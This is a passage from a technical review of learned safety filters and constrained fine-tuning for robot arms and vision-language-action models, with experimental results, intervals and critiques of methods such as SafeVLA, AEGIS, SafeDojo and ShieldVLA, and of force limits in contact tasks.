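In the first trials, an operator steered the arm with a virtual-reality headset. Without the filter, pulling up sharply on the closed end of the bag emptied it onto the table. With the filter, the backup policy took over and prevented the pull. When the operator held the closed end and moved the bag from side to side, the filter slowed the motion but allowed it. It did not intervene when the operator lifted the bag by its open end. These demonstrations have no failure counts, but they suggest that the filter responds to how the arm holds the bag rather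 than blocking all lifting.

Nakamura and colleagues then tested the same filter on two policies, each trained to imitate 100 demonstrations. For the weak policy, the demonstrators sealed the bag's opening from the inside and lifted the bag by its closed end. The policy therefore learned a motion that spills sweets from an open bag, although none of its demonstrations included a spill. For the strong policy, the demonstrators gripped the bag in the middle.

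The weak policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials without the filter (95% interval 48–89%) and in 4 of 15 with it (11–52%), which is the 63.6% reduction the paper reports. An exact test gives p ≈ 0.03, so the filter probably helped, but the true reduction could be from about 11% to 85%.

The spills were also much smaller with the filter. The unfiltered policy often spilled around 85% of the bag. Of the four spills with the filter, three were a single sweet and the fourth was 24% of the bag. For sweets on a table, the size of a spill matters more than the number of trials with one.

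The strong policy spilled one sweet in 15 trials without the filter and one in 15 with it. The filter did not stop the policy from lifting the bag, but 15 trials are too few to rule out that it would block up to 18% of good lifts.

These tests don't show whether the filter avoids spills by keeping the arm from lifting the bag. The researchers counted only trials in which the arm had grasped the bag, and for the weak policy they reported spills but not completed lifts.

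### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

When the original filter intervenes, it gives full control to the backup policy, which has no information about the task. Once the arm is safe again, the base policy may propose the same lift, and the filter will reject it again.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, replaced the switch with a gradual rule, similar to the barrier functions that slow a gripper near a wall. Their filter accepts an action a in latent state z if

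$$Q(z,a)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ \alpha\,\big(Q(z,a^{\text{safe}})-\varepsilon\big)$$

Here Q is the reachability value after taking an action, a^safe is the backup policy's action, ε is a small threshold, and α is between 0 and 1. The filter chooses the action closest to the one the base policy proposed, among those that pass.

Suppose ε is 0.05, α is 0.85 and the safest action has a value of 0.65. The filter then accepts any action with a value of at least 0.56. If the safest action's value is only 0.15, the minimum falls to 0.135. Each step can therefore reduce the margin above ε by at most 15%. A switching filter with the same ε would accept every action with a value above 0.05 and replace the others completely.

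The rule needs a value function that changes gradually from one action to the next. The original margin comes from a classifier, which jumps from safe to failed when the first sweet falls out. A value function trained on this margin is almost flat until the robot is close to failure, so most candidate actions look equally safe. The researchers prove a bound on how steep the value function can be:

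$$L_V\ \le\ L_\ell\cdot\max\Big\{1,\ \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\Big\}\qquad\text{if }\gamma L_f<1$$

L_V and L_ℓ are the largest slopes of the value function and the margin, and L_f is the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between two states. The theorem shows that, under these conditions, a smooth margin makes the value function smooth, but not that a steep margin always makes the value function steep.

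The conditions are also strict. With the γ of 0.995 used on the physical arm, L_f must be below about 1.005, so nearby states can move apart by no more than about 0.5% per step. Contact can easily break this limit, for example when two almost identical pushes leave one block standing and topple the other. According to the paper, contact can make the bound weak, and the bound's assumptions may not hold in a learned latent space.

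To smooth the margin, training penalises steep slopes at points between safe and failed examples, using the same labels as before. In a simulated car test, this cut the largest jump in the margin between two steps from 1.2 to 0.17 without making the classifier less accurate.

The value function also has to be accurate for actions that the base policy is likely to propose. The original method trains it mainly on the backup policy's actions, which might never include grasping the bag. The new method takes half of its practice episodes from a task policy. This helped when the arm started with the bag already in its grip and replayed an unsafe lift. Without the added episodes, the filter moved the arm erratically and spilled sweets in 20% of trials. However, a filter trained this way may need retraining when the base policy changes.

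While the robot runs, the filter draws about 7,600 candidate actions and scores them in 10 milliseconds. It can do this because Q scores each action directly, without using the world model to predict what happens next. Scoring just 30 candidates with the world model took 115 milliseconds.

The main test used a policy trained on both safe and unsafe ways to grip the bag. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions, chosen to make the policy use an unsafe grip, a safe grip or a mixture of the two.

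| Filter | Unsafe start: lifted safely | Safe start: lifted safely | Mixed start: lifted safely | All trials: spilled | All trials: stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 15% | 62% | 0% |
| Switching | 10% | 100% | 5% | 0% | 62% |
| Gradual, original margin | 0% | 100% | 15% | 0% | 62% |
| Gradual, smooth margin | 100% | 100% | 40% | 0% | 20% |

The switching filter prevented every spill, but the arm completed 23 of 60 lifts, the same number as without a filter. The gradual filter with a smooth margin also prevented every spill, and the arm completed 48 of 60 lifts (95% interval 68–88%). Both filters used the same value function, so the improvement comes from how they corrected the actions. The gradual filter did not help when the researchers used the original margin.

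The overall success rate of 80% depends on the choice of starting positions. Most of the additional lifts came from the unsafe start, where the filter steered the arm to a better grip every time. From the mixed start, the arm still stalled in 12 of 20 trials. The researchers explain that the filter sometimes pushes the arm into situations the base policy did not see in training, and the policy then cannot continue. Zero spills in 60 trials is consistent with a true spill rate of up to about 5%.

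*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) uses another way to avoid abrupt switches. It trains a network to add a correction to a fixed policy's action while changing the action as little as possible. Training takes about four hours and is specific to that policy.

### Specifying the constraint with a picture

All these filters need newly labelled failures and a new value function whenever the constraint changes. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user show the robot a picture of the outcome to avoid.

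The value function takes the robot's current latent state and an encoding of an image of the failure to avoid. In each practice episode, the algorithm picks a random image from the recordings and treats it as the failure. It measures how close the robot is to failing by how similar the current state is to that image. After enough episodes, the filter can use a new image without retraining.

The world model's measure of similarity is a poor guide to safety because two images can look alike for unrelated reasons. Agrawal and colleagues therefore train a small network to judge similarity by the positions of objects. In a simulated car test, the filter classed 48% of unsafe states as safe without this network and 8% with it. A filter trained for a single constraint made this error on 4% of unsafe states, but on 8% when it used the same similarity measure, so the loss of accuracy seems to come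 from the measure and not from the ability to change constraints.

Conformal calibration sets the threshold for how similar a state must be to the picture to count as a failure. In the main test on a physical arm, the threshold was set to recognise at least 90% of the cases people would label as the same failure. This guarantee covers recognising a failure once it has happened, but not predicting or avoiding one.

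In that test, a Franka arm swept small objects across a table with a brush. The researchers recorded 30 sweeps towards various forbidden regions and replayed them with the filter on. For comparison, they trained three ordinary latent filters, each for one region, and assigned every picture to one of the three. AnySafe had a higher success rate, and fewer than 2% of the recorded states were inside the forbidden region. The 2% figure is a share of time steps, so it does not show how many of the 30 sweeps entered the region.

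The fixed filters were bound to do badly when a picture showed a forbidden region that none of them had been trained on. In one replay, the forbidden region lay between two of the trained ones, and only AnySafe detected the danger. The comparison therefore shows that AnySafe is more flexible, but not that it is safer for a constraint known in advance.

Users can also change how cautious the filter is after training. In 15 replays at each setting, raising the required recognition rate from 90% to 99% kept the objects further from the forbidden region.

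AnySafe handles only pictures similar to its training images. It also needs the positions of objects in 300 labelled recordings, which takes more work than marking the first frame that shows a spill. It may suit forbidden regions better than toppled blocks, because a forbidden region is easy to show in one picture. A toppled block can lie in many places, so the similarity measure would have to learn to ignore the block's position.

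### When objects behave differently

A filter can fail on objects that move differently from those it was trained on. Nakamura and colleagues replayed one unsafe lift with bags their filter had never seen, and with the usual red Skittles bag on a black cloth. The filter prevented spills from the red bag and from new green and purple Skittles bags, but not from stiffer bags of Classic and Peanut M&Ms. With the Classic bag, it began to intervene before the spill but could not stop it. The researchers suggest that the pretrained vision network recognised the new bags as similar, while the prediction network had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

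Cao and Bansal found a similar weakness in the original latent filter when their robot arm threw a tomato from a dustpan. The filter could rarely prevent a miss if the recorded throw jerked the tomato out unusually hard. UNISafe and their own adaptive filter still prevented misses in many of these throws.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) measures the effect of varying physics in simulation. A robot arm had to tilt one block so that a second block on top of it slid onto a third. The sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness stayed fixed in one version of the task and changed between attempts in the other, where the robot could not observe them. The results below are for a DreamerV3 base policy.

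| Filter | Fixed physics: failed | Fixed physics: finished | Varying physics: failed | Varying physics: finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 43% | 54% | 44% |
| Original latent filter | 39% | 60% | 54% | 45% |
| Robust filter (LUCID) | 18% | 81% | 19% | 73% |

The original filter helped when the physics was fixed but made no difference to the failure rate when the physics varied. Each policy had 2,000 attempts in the varying case, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The filter's value function averages over possible outcomes. If an action has a 70% chance of leading to a value of +0.8 and a 30% chance of leading to −0.6, the average is +0.38, so the filter accepts the action despite the 30% chance of making a fall unavoidable.

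LUCID trains the filter against an opponent that changes each prediction to the most harmful plausible one. The changed prediction must stay close to the world model's original and avoid states unlike those in the recordings, and conformal calibration sets both limits. Without the second limit, the opponent produced impossible falls. The filter then became so cautious that the arm never finished the task, and 43% of attempts still failed.

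The robust filter also helped when the physics was fixed, because information missing from the images can make outcomes uncertain too. In Kim and colleagues' test with an opaque bottle of rice, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the motions that caused a spill. With a touch sensor added, the model made this mistake once in 50 trials.

Seo and Bajcsy tested LUCID on a physical arm that had to slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate without dropping or flipping it. They replayed 20 successful and 30 failed recordings on three spatula surfaces with different friction. LUCID cut the failure rate from 44% to 13%. The original latent filter prevented failures only on some surfaces.

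Preventing a failure does not complete the task. In another simulated test, the researchers replayed 100 successful block-pouring recordings under 20 physics settings each. LUCID reduced failures from 47% to 11%, but completed attempts rose only from 33% to 34%. With LUCID, more than half of the attempts ended with the block neither fallen nor delivered, because a recording cannot adjust after the filter interrupts it.

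## Do the findings hold for large vision-language-action models?

The filters described so far guarded policies that were each trained for one task. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a large pretrained model that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into robot actions. One VLA can perform many tasks.

The earlier pattern mostly holds for VLAs. Lagrangian training lowers the average cost but does not guarantee safety in any particular episode. Run-time filters prevent more collisions but often keep the robot from finishing its task. Two designs from 2026 combine elements of both approaches, and both did better than plain Lagrangian training in their developers' own tests.

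VLAs learn mainly by imitating demonstrations. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeVLA-Bench* that nothing in current training penalises an unsafe path to the goal. Repeating the pretraining with a constraint would be expensive, so engineers usually start from a finished VLA. They can train it further with a safety signal (*fine-tuning*) or leave it unchanged and filter its actions.

### How often VLAs succeed unsafely

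SafeVLA-Bench adds safety checks to two existing sets of simulated tasks without changing the tasks. LIBERO has a Franka arm working at a table, and RoboCasa-365 has a mobile robot working in kitchens. Violations include contact forces above 200 newtons, a bystander object moving more than 5 mm, and a held object tilting more than 15 degrees in transport. A check applies only if the task doesn't require violating it, so a robot may tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

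On LIBERO, 15 of the 18 policies completed more than 90% of their tasks but broke a rule in 18% to 28% of attempts. In the kitchens, 38% to 56% of each policy's *successful* attempts broke a rule. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate there, completing 82% of its tasks, but ranked sixth of nine for safety.

Some of these violations are minor. A 5 mm nudge breaks a rule here, but the block-lifting task used throughout this comparison would allow it. On one kitchen task, every policy broke a rule in every successful attempt, so the rule may be too strict for the task. But about 40% of the unsafe successes on LIBERO reached the benchmark's severe level, which is typically twice the limit, or involved the arm hitting itself.

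Fan and colleagues also ran a small test on a physical arm, in which 4 of 26 successful attempts were unsafe (95% interval about 6–34%).

Their labels can also improve a policy. They collected 1,600 attempts by π0.5, a widely used VLA, and formed 607 pairs in which both attempts succeeded from the same start but only one was safe. They then used direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred example in each pair. The share of safe attempts rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8% over three training runs, while task success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The method requires neither a cost budget nor a filter, but they tested it on only one set of ten tasks.

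### SafeVLA: fine-tuning with a multiplier

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, were the first to apply constrained optimisation systematically to a VLA. They built Safety-CHORES, a set of simulated household tasks in which a wheeled robot with one arm must find an object, pick one up, or do both ("Fetch"). The cost counts five kinds of incident:

- getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in a tight corner
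- hitting something the robot saw earlier but can no longer see
- damaging fragile objects near the target
- knocking down something precariously placed
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove

Each incident, including each repeated collision, adds 1 to the total cost. The project page for *SafeVLA* describes an unprotected robot that scattered billiard balls across the floor and repeatedly hit a drawer with its arm. It still completed its task, so the attempt would count as a success if only the success rate were measured.

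The researchers started from SPOC, a model trained by imitation, and fine-tuned it with the usual multiplier update. They compared the result with FLaRe, which fine-tunes for task success alone, and with a version of FLaRe that subtracts a fixed penalty for each incident.

| Method | Find: success | Find: cost | Pick up: success | Pick up: cost | Fetch: success | Fetch: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
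| SPOC, imitation only | 43% | 13.5 | 86% | 10.3 | 14% | 14.0 |
| FLaRe | 82% | 12.4 | 91% | 7.1 | 61% | 43.4 |
| FLaRe with fixed penalty | 75% | 4.8 | 92% | 7.5 | 45% | 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 87% | 1.9 | 93% | 0.4 | 64% | 8.1 |

SafeVLA cut the total cost over the three tasks by 84% compared with FLaRe, with slightly higher success rates. On the finding task, its measured costs also stayed within or close to their budgets, at 1.16, 1.85 and 5.91 incidents per episode for budgets of 1.16, 2.32 and 5.80.

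SafeVLA exceeded its cost budget when the scenes looked different. Zhang and colleagues changed the colours, lighting and materials, separately and together. The cost on the finding task exceeded the budget of 2.32 in all four conditions and reached 3.2 when everything changed, though this was still far below FLaRe's cost in ordinary scenes. On Fetch, new colours alone raised the cost to 15.3. The paper gives the ordinary Fetch cost as 8.08 in one place and 8.98 in another. If the Fetch budget was a fifth of FLaRe's cost, as on the finding task, it was about 8.7, so it is unclear whether SafeVLA met it even in ordinary scenes.

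SafeVLA also made the worst episodes safer, as the highest cost in the researchers' plot of test episodes fell from 358 with FLaRe to 10. The plot probably shows the finding task, since the average cost on Fetch was already about 8. When the researchers set tasks that no robot could complete, SafeVLA had an average cost of 2.2, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe, so its improvement in safety did not come only from completing tasks more quickly.

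The training scenes mattered as much as the algorithm. When Zhang and colleagues trained with the same multiplier in simple one-room scenes without the staged hazards, the cost on the finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0, slightly higher than with a fixed penalty. The robot probably made too few violations in the simple rooms to learn how to avoid them. SafeVLA's full training took 15 to 25 million simulated steps per task.

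### AEGIS: a barrier layer without training

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that fine-tuning a VLA needs a lot of computing and safe robot data, and that it treats safety as a soft objective, so the robot may still behave dangerously in unfamiliar situations. Their alternative, AEGIS, leaves the VLA unchanged and corrects its actions with a control barrier function.

A barrier function requires the locations of obstacles, but a VLA receives only images and words. AEGIS therefore uses a separate vision-language model to identify the most critical obstacle from the instruction and the scene. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras measure its shape. AEGIS then fits one ellipsoid around the obstacle and another around the gripper, and uses the distance between them as the barrier function. Correcting an action takes 0.36 milliseconds, less than 2% of the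 control cycle.

The researchers prove that the gripper will never hit the obstacle if AEGIS identifies the right obstacle and both ellipsoids fully enclose their objects. The software does not ensure the second condition, because it removes stray measurements by discarding the 20% of points farthest from the obstacle's centre, which can cut off a real edge or handle. The proof also does not cover the rest of the arm or any obstacle except the one chosen.

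To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks, either close to the target object or in the arm's path. Across 1,600 episodes with π0.5, AEGIS raised the share of collision-free episodes from 17% to 69%. The share of completed tasks also rose, from 58% to 68%, because the unfiltered arm often knocked obstacles into its own path. They attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors, and some to parts of the arm that the filter does not protect. They also ran AEGIS on a physical arm but published only videos of those trials, without counts.

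### SafeDojo: practising inside a video model

*SafeDojo* (2026) keeps the Lagrangian method but trains the VLA in a world model, here a video generator adapted to predict what the cameras would show after each action. From each starting image, the VLA makes 16 imagined attempts. One network scores the predicted frames for task success, and another predicts the probability that the arm touches an obstacle at each step. The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities.

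Training then compares the attempts with one another. For each attempt, it calculates how many standard deviations the reward and cost lie above the group's average, and combines them:

$$\hat A^{\text{safe}}=\hat A^{\text{reward}}-\eta\,\hat A^{\text{cost}}$$

η is the Lagrange multiplier. Suppose an attempt has a reward one standard deviation above average and a cost two standard deviations above. With η at 0.2, its score is 0.6 and training makes such attempts more likely. With η at 0.6, its score is −0.2 and training makes them less likely.

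The multiplier is meant to adjust itself to the budget of 0.2, but training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, and the settings allow η to fall by at most 0.01 per update. The starting value therefore had a large effect. In a test on one task, 58% of attempts were completed without a collision when the starting value was 0.2, compared with 26% when it was 0.6. Keeping the multiplier fixed instead of adapting it lowered this share only from 48% to 46%. An engineer using SafeDojo therefore still has to tune a penalty weight.

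The paper also has the most useful comparison of the approaches, because it applies SafeVLA's constrained training, AEGIS and SafeDojo to the same VLA. The base policy is a version of OpenVLA-OFT fine-tuned on collision-free demonstrations. Each simulation percentage is based on 800 episodes, and each physical-robot percentage is based on 50 trials on Franka arms, ten for each of five tasks. The collision-free figures are averages of the published results for each task.

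| Method | Obstacle near target: no collision | Obstacle near target: finished safely | Obstacle in path: no collision | Obstacle in path: finished safely | Physical: finished | Physical: finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 63.9% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 43.4% | 20% | 10% |
| AEGIS | 81.5% | 28.5% | 88.5% | 30.5% | 18% | 16% |
| SafeVLA | 71.3% | 45.0% | 75.9% | 49.5% | 40% | 36% |
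| SafeDojo | 72.8% | 53.3% | 73.8% | 49.6% | 76% | 70% |

The AEGIS filter prevented the most collisions in simulation but finished the fewest tasks safely. The fine-tuned policies do better when the robot has to complete its task as well as avoid collisions.

AEGIS raised the completion rate in its developers' test but lowered it here, from 52% to about 33%. One likely reason is that this base policy already avoided most collisions, so the filter had fewer to prevent and more chances to disrupt the task. Hu and colleagues explain that the filter can lift the arm to heights that are rare in the VLA's training data, where the VLA may behave erratically. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues saw the same problem with their filter.

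SafeDojo's advantage over SafeVLA depends on where the obstacles are. All the methods trained only with obstacles near the target, and SafeDojo was clearly ahead in that setting. With obstacles in the arm's path, SafeDojo and SafeVLA were equally good at finishing safely.

On the physical arms, SafeDojo finished safely in 35 of 50 trials (95% interval about 56–81%), compared with 18 of 50 for SafeVLA (24–50%). Most of this gain came from finishing more tasks, since collisions were similarly rare among completed tasks (3 of 38 for SafeDojo and 2 of 20 for SafeVLA). WoVR, which also trains in a world model but has no safety constraint, completed 33 tasks and hit the obstacle in 22 of them. The world model seems to help the robot finish tasks, and the constraint seems to reduce collisions.

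SafeDojo's imagined practice causes no damage, but it trained its models on 750 recorded collisions for each group of four tasks, all in simulation. For the physical arms, SafeDojo added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no real collisions. The contact labels record only whether the arm touched the obstacle, so they don't distinguish a light brush from a hard blow.

*SafeDojo* acknowledges that its predicted cost does not establish that the original constraint holds in deployment. The selected policy had a predicted cost of 0.10, half the training budget, yet more than a quarter of the simulated test episodes included a collision.

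### ShieldVLA: reward or safety, state by state

Lagrangian training combines reward and cost in a single objective, and Tayal and Nambi (2026) argue in *ShieldVLA* that this makes policies too cautious in some states and leaves violations in others. Their method uses a learned safe set to decide which goal to pursue in each state. It trains a critic Q with the discounted reachability equation described earlier, so a low value means that failure may be unavoidable after the action. For each observation o, the policy update then minimises

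$$L(o)=\begin{cases}L_{\text{reward}}(o) & \text{if } Q(o,\bar a)>\delta\\[2pt] -\beta\,Q(o,\bar a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here ā is the policy's average action and δ is a small threshold. If the critic rates the action as safe, the update is ordinary reinforcement learning, without regard to safety. Otherwise, the update leaves out the reward and changes the action to raise its safety value. For example, an arm would learn only to reach faster while crossing an empty part of the table, and only to avoid a block when about to hit it.

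The method still adjusts a multiplier, the weight β, but applies it only to states that the critic flags. The weight never drops below 0.5, so the safety correction remains even when the policy comes within budget.

Despite its name, ShieldVLA is not a shield in the sense used here, because it has no proof of safety and doesn't check the robot's actions. It uses the critic only during training, and the robot then runs the fine-tuned VLA alone.

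The critic needs a safety margin for every camera frame, but nobody has labelled millions of frames. Tayal and Nambi use a vision-language model to score each frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. They then calibrate the weighted total of these scores using one label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened.

These scores predict danger only weakly. On the Safety-CHORES navigation task, a frame from an unsafe episode scored as more dangerous than one from a safe episode 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is partly because the test counts every frame of an unsafe episode as unsafe, including harmless ones at the start. But on a wheeled TurtleBot robot, where the true distances were known, the figure was still only 61% for frames shortly before contact.

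### ShieldVLA compared with SafeVLA

Tayal and Nambi tested the method in five simulated environments, with 200 episodes each. In Franka-Reach, an arm guided by OpenVLA-OFT must reach a target without touching an upright cylinder. The barrier filter in the table is a baseline that works from camera images. Success here means reaching the goal without any violation.

| Task | No protection: success / cost | SafeVLA: success / cost | Barrier filter: success / cost | ShieldVLA: success / cost |
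|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka-Reach | 0.10 / 45.0 | 0.34 / 13.4 | 0.29 / 6.8 | 0.45 / 3.5 |
| Safety-CHORES Fetch | 0.15 / 14.1 | 0.34 / 9.0 | 0.18 / 6.3 | 0.49 / 5.5 |
| Safety-CHORES Nav | 0.45 / 13.2 | 0.59 / 1.8 | 0.24 / 1.2 | 0.68 / 1.4 |
| TurtleBot navigation | 0.30 / 22.2 | 0.34 / 14.6 | 0.38 / 12.1 | 0.54 / 6.9 |
| Car among obstacles | 0.08 / 45.7 | 0.22 / 2.7 | 0.18 / 1.3 | 0.32 / 1.3 |

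ShieldVLA had a higher success rate and a lower cost than SafeVLA on every task. On the two tasks that involve an arm, the differences in success rate are unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.02 for Franka-Reach and 0.002 for Fetch). ShieldVLA's results varied little across three training runs, but there are no repeated runs of SafeVLA to compare them with.

The strict definition of success probably explains why SafeVLA scores 0.34 on Fetch here and 0.64 in its own paper. If the two policies are equivalent, nearly half of the fetches counted as successes in SafeVLA's paper included a violation.

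ShieldVLA is still far from safe in absolute terms. On Franka-Reach, with a single obstacle, more than half its attempts missed the target or broke the constraint. Its cost of 3.5 exceeded the training budget of 2.0, and on the TurtleBot task its cost of 6.9 was more than twice the budget. The unit of cost on Franka-Reach is unclear. Episodes are supposed to end when the arm touches the cylinder, so a cost of 45 cannot be a count of first contacts.

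The barrier filter had a lower cost than SafeVLA on all five tasks but a lower success rate on four, much like AEGIS in the SafeDojo comparison. On Safety-CHORES Nav it even had a slightly lower cost than ShieldVLA (1.22 compared with 1.44), but it reached the goal safely in only 24% of episodes.

### What the gate contributes

ShieldVLA differs from SafeVLA in both its critic and its gate, so Tayal and Nambi tested the gate separately. They kept the critic and its training labels but replaced the gate with a Lagrangian penalty based on the critic's value. They ran this test only on TurtleBot navigation:

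| Method | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 0.34 | 14.6 |
| Reachability critic with Lagrangian penalty | 0.33 | 7.8 |
| Reachability critic with gate (ShieldVLA) | 0.54 | 6.9 |

The critic accounts for most of the reduction in cost, and the gate accounts for the gain in success. The penalty was zero whenever the critic's value was positive, so, like the gate, it had no effect in clearly safe states. The main difference is that the gate switches off the reward in dangerous states, while the penalty version keeps optimizing for it. It is unknown whether this helps a robot arm as much as a wheeled robot.

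Another test replaced the vision-language model's scores with a signal that recorded only whether a collision had occurred. On Fetch, this version succeeded more often than the full method (0.60 compared with 0.49) but had a higher cost (7.1 compared with 5.5). On Franka-Reach, it succeeded less often (0.25 compared with 0.45) but had a lower cost (1.2 compared with 3.5), which was within the budget that the full method exceeded. The detailed scores seem to make the robot bolder on some tasks and more careful on others, so the collision signal is worth trying first if a reliable collision sensor is available.

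ShieldVLA was also less affected by changes in appearance. When colours and lighting both changed, its cost on Fetch rose from 5.5 to 7.2, while SafeVLA's rose from 9.0 to 12.7. The fine-tuned policy itself must depend less on colour and light, because the critic and gate are inactive once training ends. This rules out Tayal and Nambi's suggestion that the critic becomes more cautious in unfamiliar scenes and the gate intervenes earlier.

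Fine-tuning ShieldVLA took about 190 GPU-hours for Franka-Reach and 700 for Fetch. All of its results come from simulation, and the researchers expect to recalibrate the image scores and retune the threshold δ for a physical robot. SafeDojo's 50 trials per method on real arms are better evidence that a fine-tuned VLA can stay safe outside a simulator, although the trials tested only whether the arm avoided a box.

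## What changes when the task needs sustained contact force?

In most of the tasks described so far, hard contact is an accident. But a robot has to press on things to plug in a connector, polish a panel or wipe a table. The danger in these tasks is that it presses too hard, and banning contact altogether would make them impossible.

*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai et al., 2025) defines a contact-rich task as one that needs sustained, changing contact in which motion and force are tightly coupled. Examples include inserting a peg, grinding a surface and pushing a box. The definition excludes obstacle avoidance, and it excludes simple picking and placing because the contact stays fixed once the gripper has closed. The survey also leaves out hitting, throwing and catching, in which contact is momentary. By this definition, the air-hockey task described earlier is not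 contact-rich.

### An arm that behaves like a spring

Robots that work in contact often use *impedance control*, which makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected its hand to a target point:

$$F=K\,(x_d-x)+D\,(\dot x_d-\dot x)$$

Here x is the position of the hand, x_d is the target, K is the stiffness of the imaginary spring and D is the strength of the damper. The policy moves the target, and in some methods it also chooses K.

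If the target lies inside a rigid surface, the hand stops at the surface and the spring stays stretched. The force is F = K·Δx, where K is the stiffness and Δx is the depth of the target below the surface. A target 1 cm below the surface produces 10 N at a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and 50 N at 5,000 N/m. In free space, the same command would move the hand by 1 cm.

Small position errors become force errors. Suppose a polishing tool should press with 10 N. At a stiffness of 5,000 N/m, the target position must be 2 mm below the surface. If the surface is 2 mm lower than estimated, the tool doesn't press at all, and if it is 2 mm higher, the tool presses with 20 N. At 1,000 N/m, the target is 10 mm below the surface, and the same errors change the force only to 8 N or 12 N.

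A soft arm is less accurate, however. A friction force of 5 N makes the tool trail its target by 5 mm at a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, but by only 1 mm at 5,000 N/m. An engineer can set a different stiffness in each direction, such as soft into the panel and stiff along it, but this requires knowing which way the surface faces, and the direction of contact can change several times during an insertion.

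### Sudden changes at the surface

Zhang, Dai and colleagues give this coupling as one of three reasons contact-rich tasks are hard to make safe. Another is that the dynamics change abruptly when an object goes from free motion to impact, sticking or sliding. Suppose a tool presses on a table with 10 N, and the friction coefficient is 0.5 when the tool is stuck and 0.4 when it slides. The tool stays still until the sideways force reaches 5 N. It then needs only 4 N to keep moving, so it jumps forward. A smooth barrier function that is valid while the tool sticks may stop being valid when it starts to slide.

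The first touch is often the hardest to control. If an arm with effective mass m hits a springy surface at speed v, and the motors add no force, the peak force is v√(mk), where k is the contact stiffness. For 2 kg at 0.1 m/s and a contact stiffness of 50,000 N/m, the peak is 32 N and arrives after about 10 milliseconds. A policy that makes 60 decisions per second may not act again until the peak has passed. Lowering the controller's stiffness does little to reduce this peak, which depends mainly on the arm's speed and mass and the contact stiffness.

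The third reason is that motor torques affect contact force only after a delay, because they change acceleration while the force depends on position. In the earlier wall example, the filter set the gripper's velocity, which changes the distance to the wall immediately. Before contact, the force is zero whatever the robot does, so a force sensor cannot detect that the arm is approaching too fast. A filter for force limits therefore has to predict when contact will happen and how stiff it will be.

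### How much force is too much?

ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025) sets the current safety requirements for industrial robot cells. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, it now incorporates ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that work close to people. ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes *quasi-static* contact, which clamps a body part in place, from *transient* contact, which only pushes it.

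Robotiq, a gripper manufacturer, gives the ISO/TS 15066 maximum for finger contact as 140 N. The industry guide *Cobot Safety* gives the same figure for a clamped chest and about twice that for transient contact. These figures come from the older specification, so anyone certifying a robot cell should check them against the 2025 text. An arm with a stiffness of 5,000 N/m reaches 140 N when its target position is 2.8 cm beneath the surface it is pressing.

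DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that limits on robot contact with people are based on either the point where pressure becomes painful or the onset of minor injury, such as swelling. The limits cover pressure as well as force because a narrow edge concentrates the same force on less skin.

The experiments below use limits between 6.5 and 50 N, well under 140 N. However, a force that is safe for a finger can still crack a connector, and the standards do not cover how much force a workpiece can withstand.

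### Learning when to be stiff

*SRL-VIC* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2024) combines Recovery RL's risk critic and backup policy with variable stiffness. The task imitates laying cable inside a wall. Without a camera, a Franka arm must move a peg 3 cm wide through a channel 5 cm wide and 70 cm long. It has to touch the walls to find the turns and push three heavy balls out of its way.

At each step, the policy chooses a movement of up to 3 cm along each horizontal axis and two stiffness values between 300 and 1,000 N/m. The critic receives only forces and torques, not the arm's position, so it can't memorise where the walls are. It learned from about 40,000 simulated movements, of which 185 exceeded the force limit.

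The experiments compared this method with the same learner without a critic or backup policy, and with two versions that kept the critic but fixed the stiffness at 300 or 1,000 N/m. The arm fixed at 300 N/m had the fewest violations, but it got stuck at the balls. Its longest push along one axis produces only 9 N of steady force, compared with 30 N at the highest stiffness. The variable-stiffness arm, which learned to be stiff in its direction of travel and soft sideways, had the second-fewest violations and the most successes.

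On a physical arm, with loose bolts in place of the balls, the policy succeeded in four of five trials (95% interval about 38–96%). After retraining with noise added to its observations, it succeeded in six of six (about 61–100%). In a differently shaped maze, it stayed within the force limit but did not find the exit. Zhang and colleagues do not give that limit in newtons, which makes the results hard to compare with later ones. The method does not guarantee the limit, because its bounds on step length and stiffness restrict how hard the arm can press at rest but not the force of an impact.

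The critic in SRL-VIC checks an action once, before it starts, although the force may rise while the arm is still carrying it out. Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani (2025), in *Bresa*, moved the check into the faster loop that controls the arm. If the estimated risk becomes too high partway through a movement, the arm abandons it and the backup policy takes over. With a limit of 30 N, they trained both versions 12 times in simulation, for 500 episodes each:

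| | Successes per 500 episodes | Violations per 500 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Check before each action | 10.5 | 271.1 |
| Check during each action | 81.6 | 165.6 |

The fast check helped a great deal, but the arm still exceeded 30 N in a third of its training episodes. The pretraining data, also simulated, contained another 6,034 violations in 50,000 movements.

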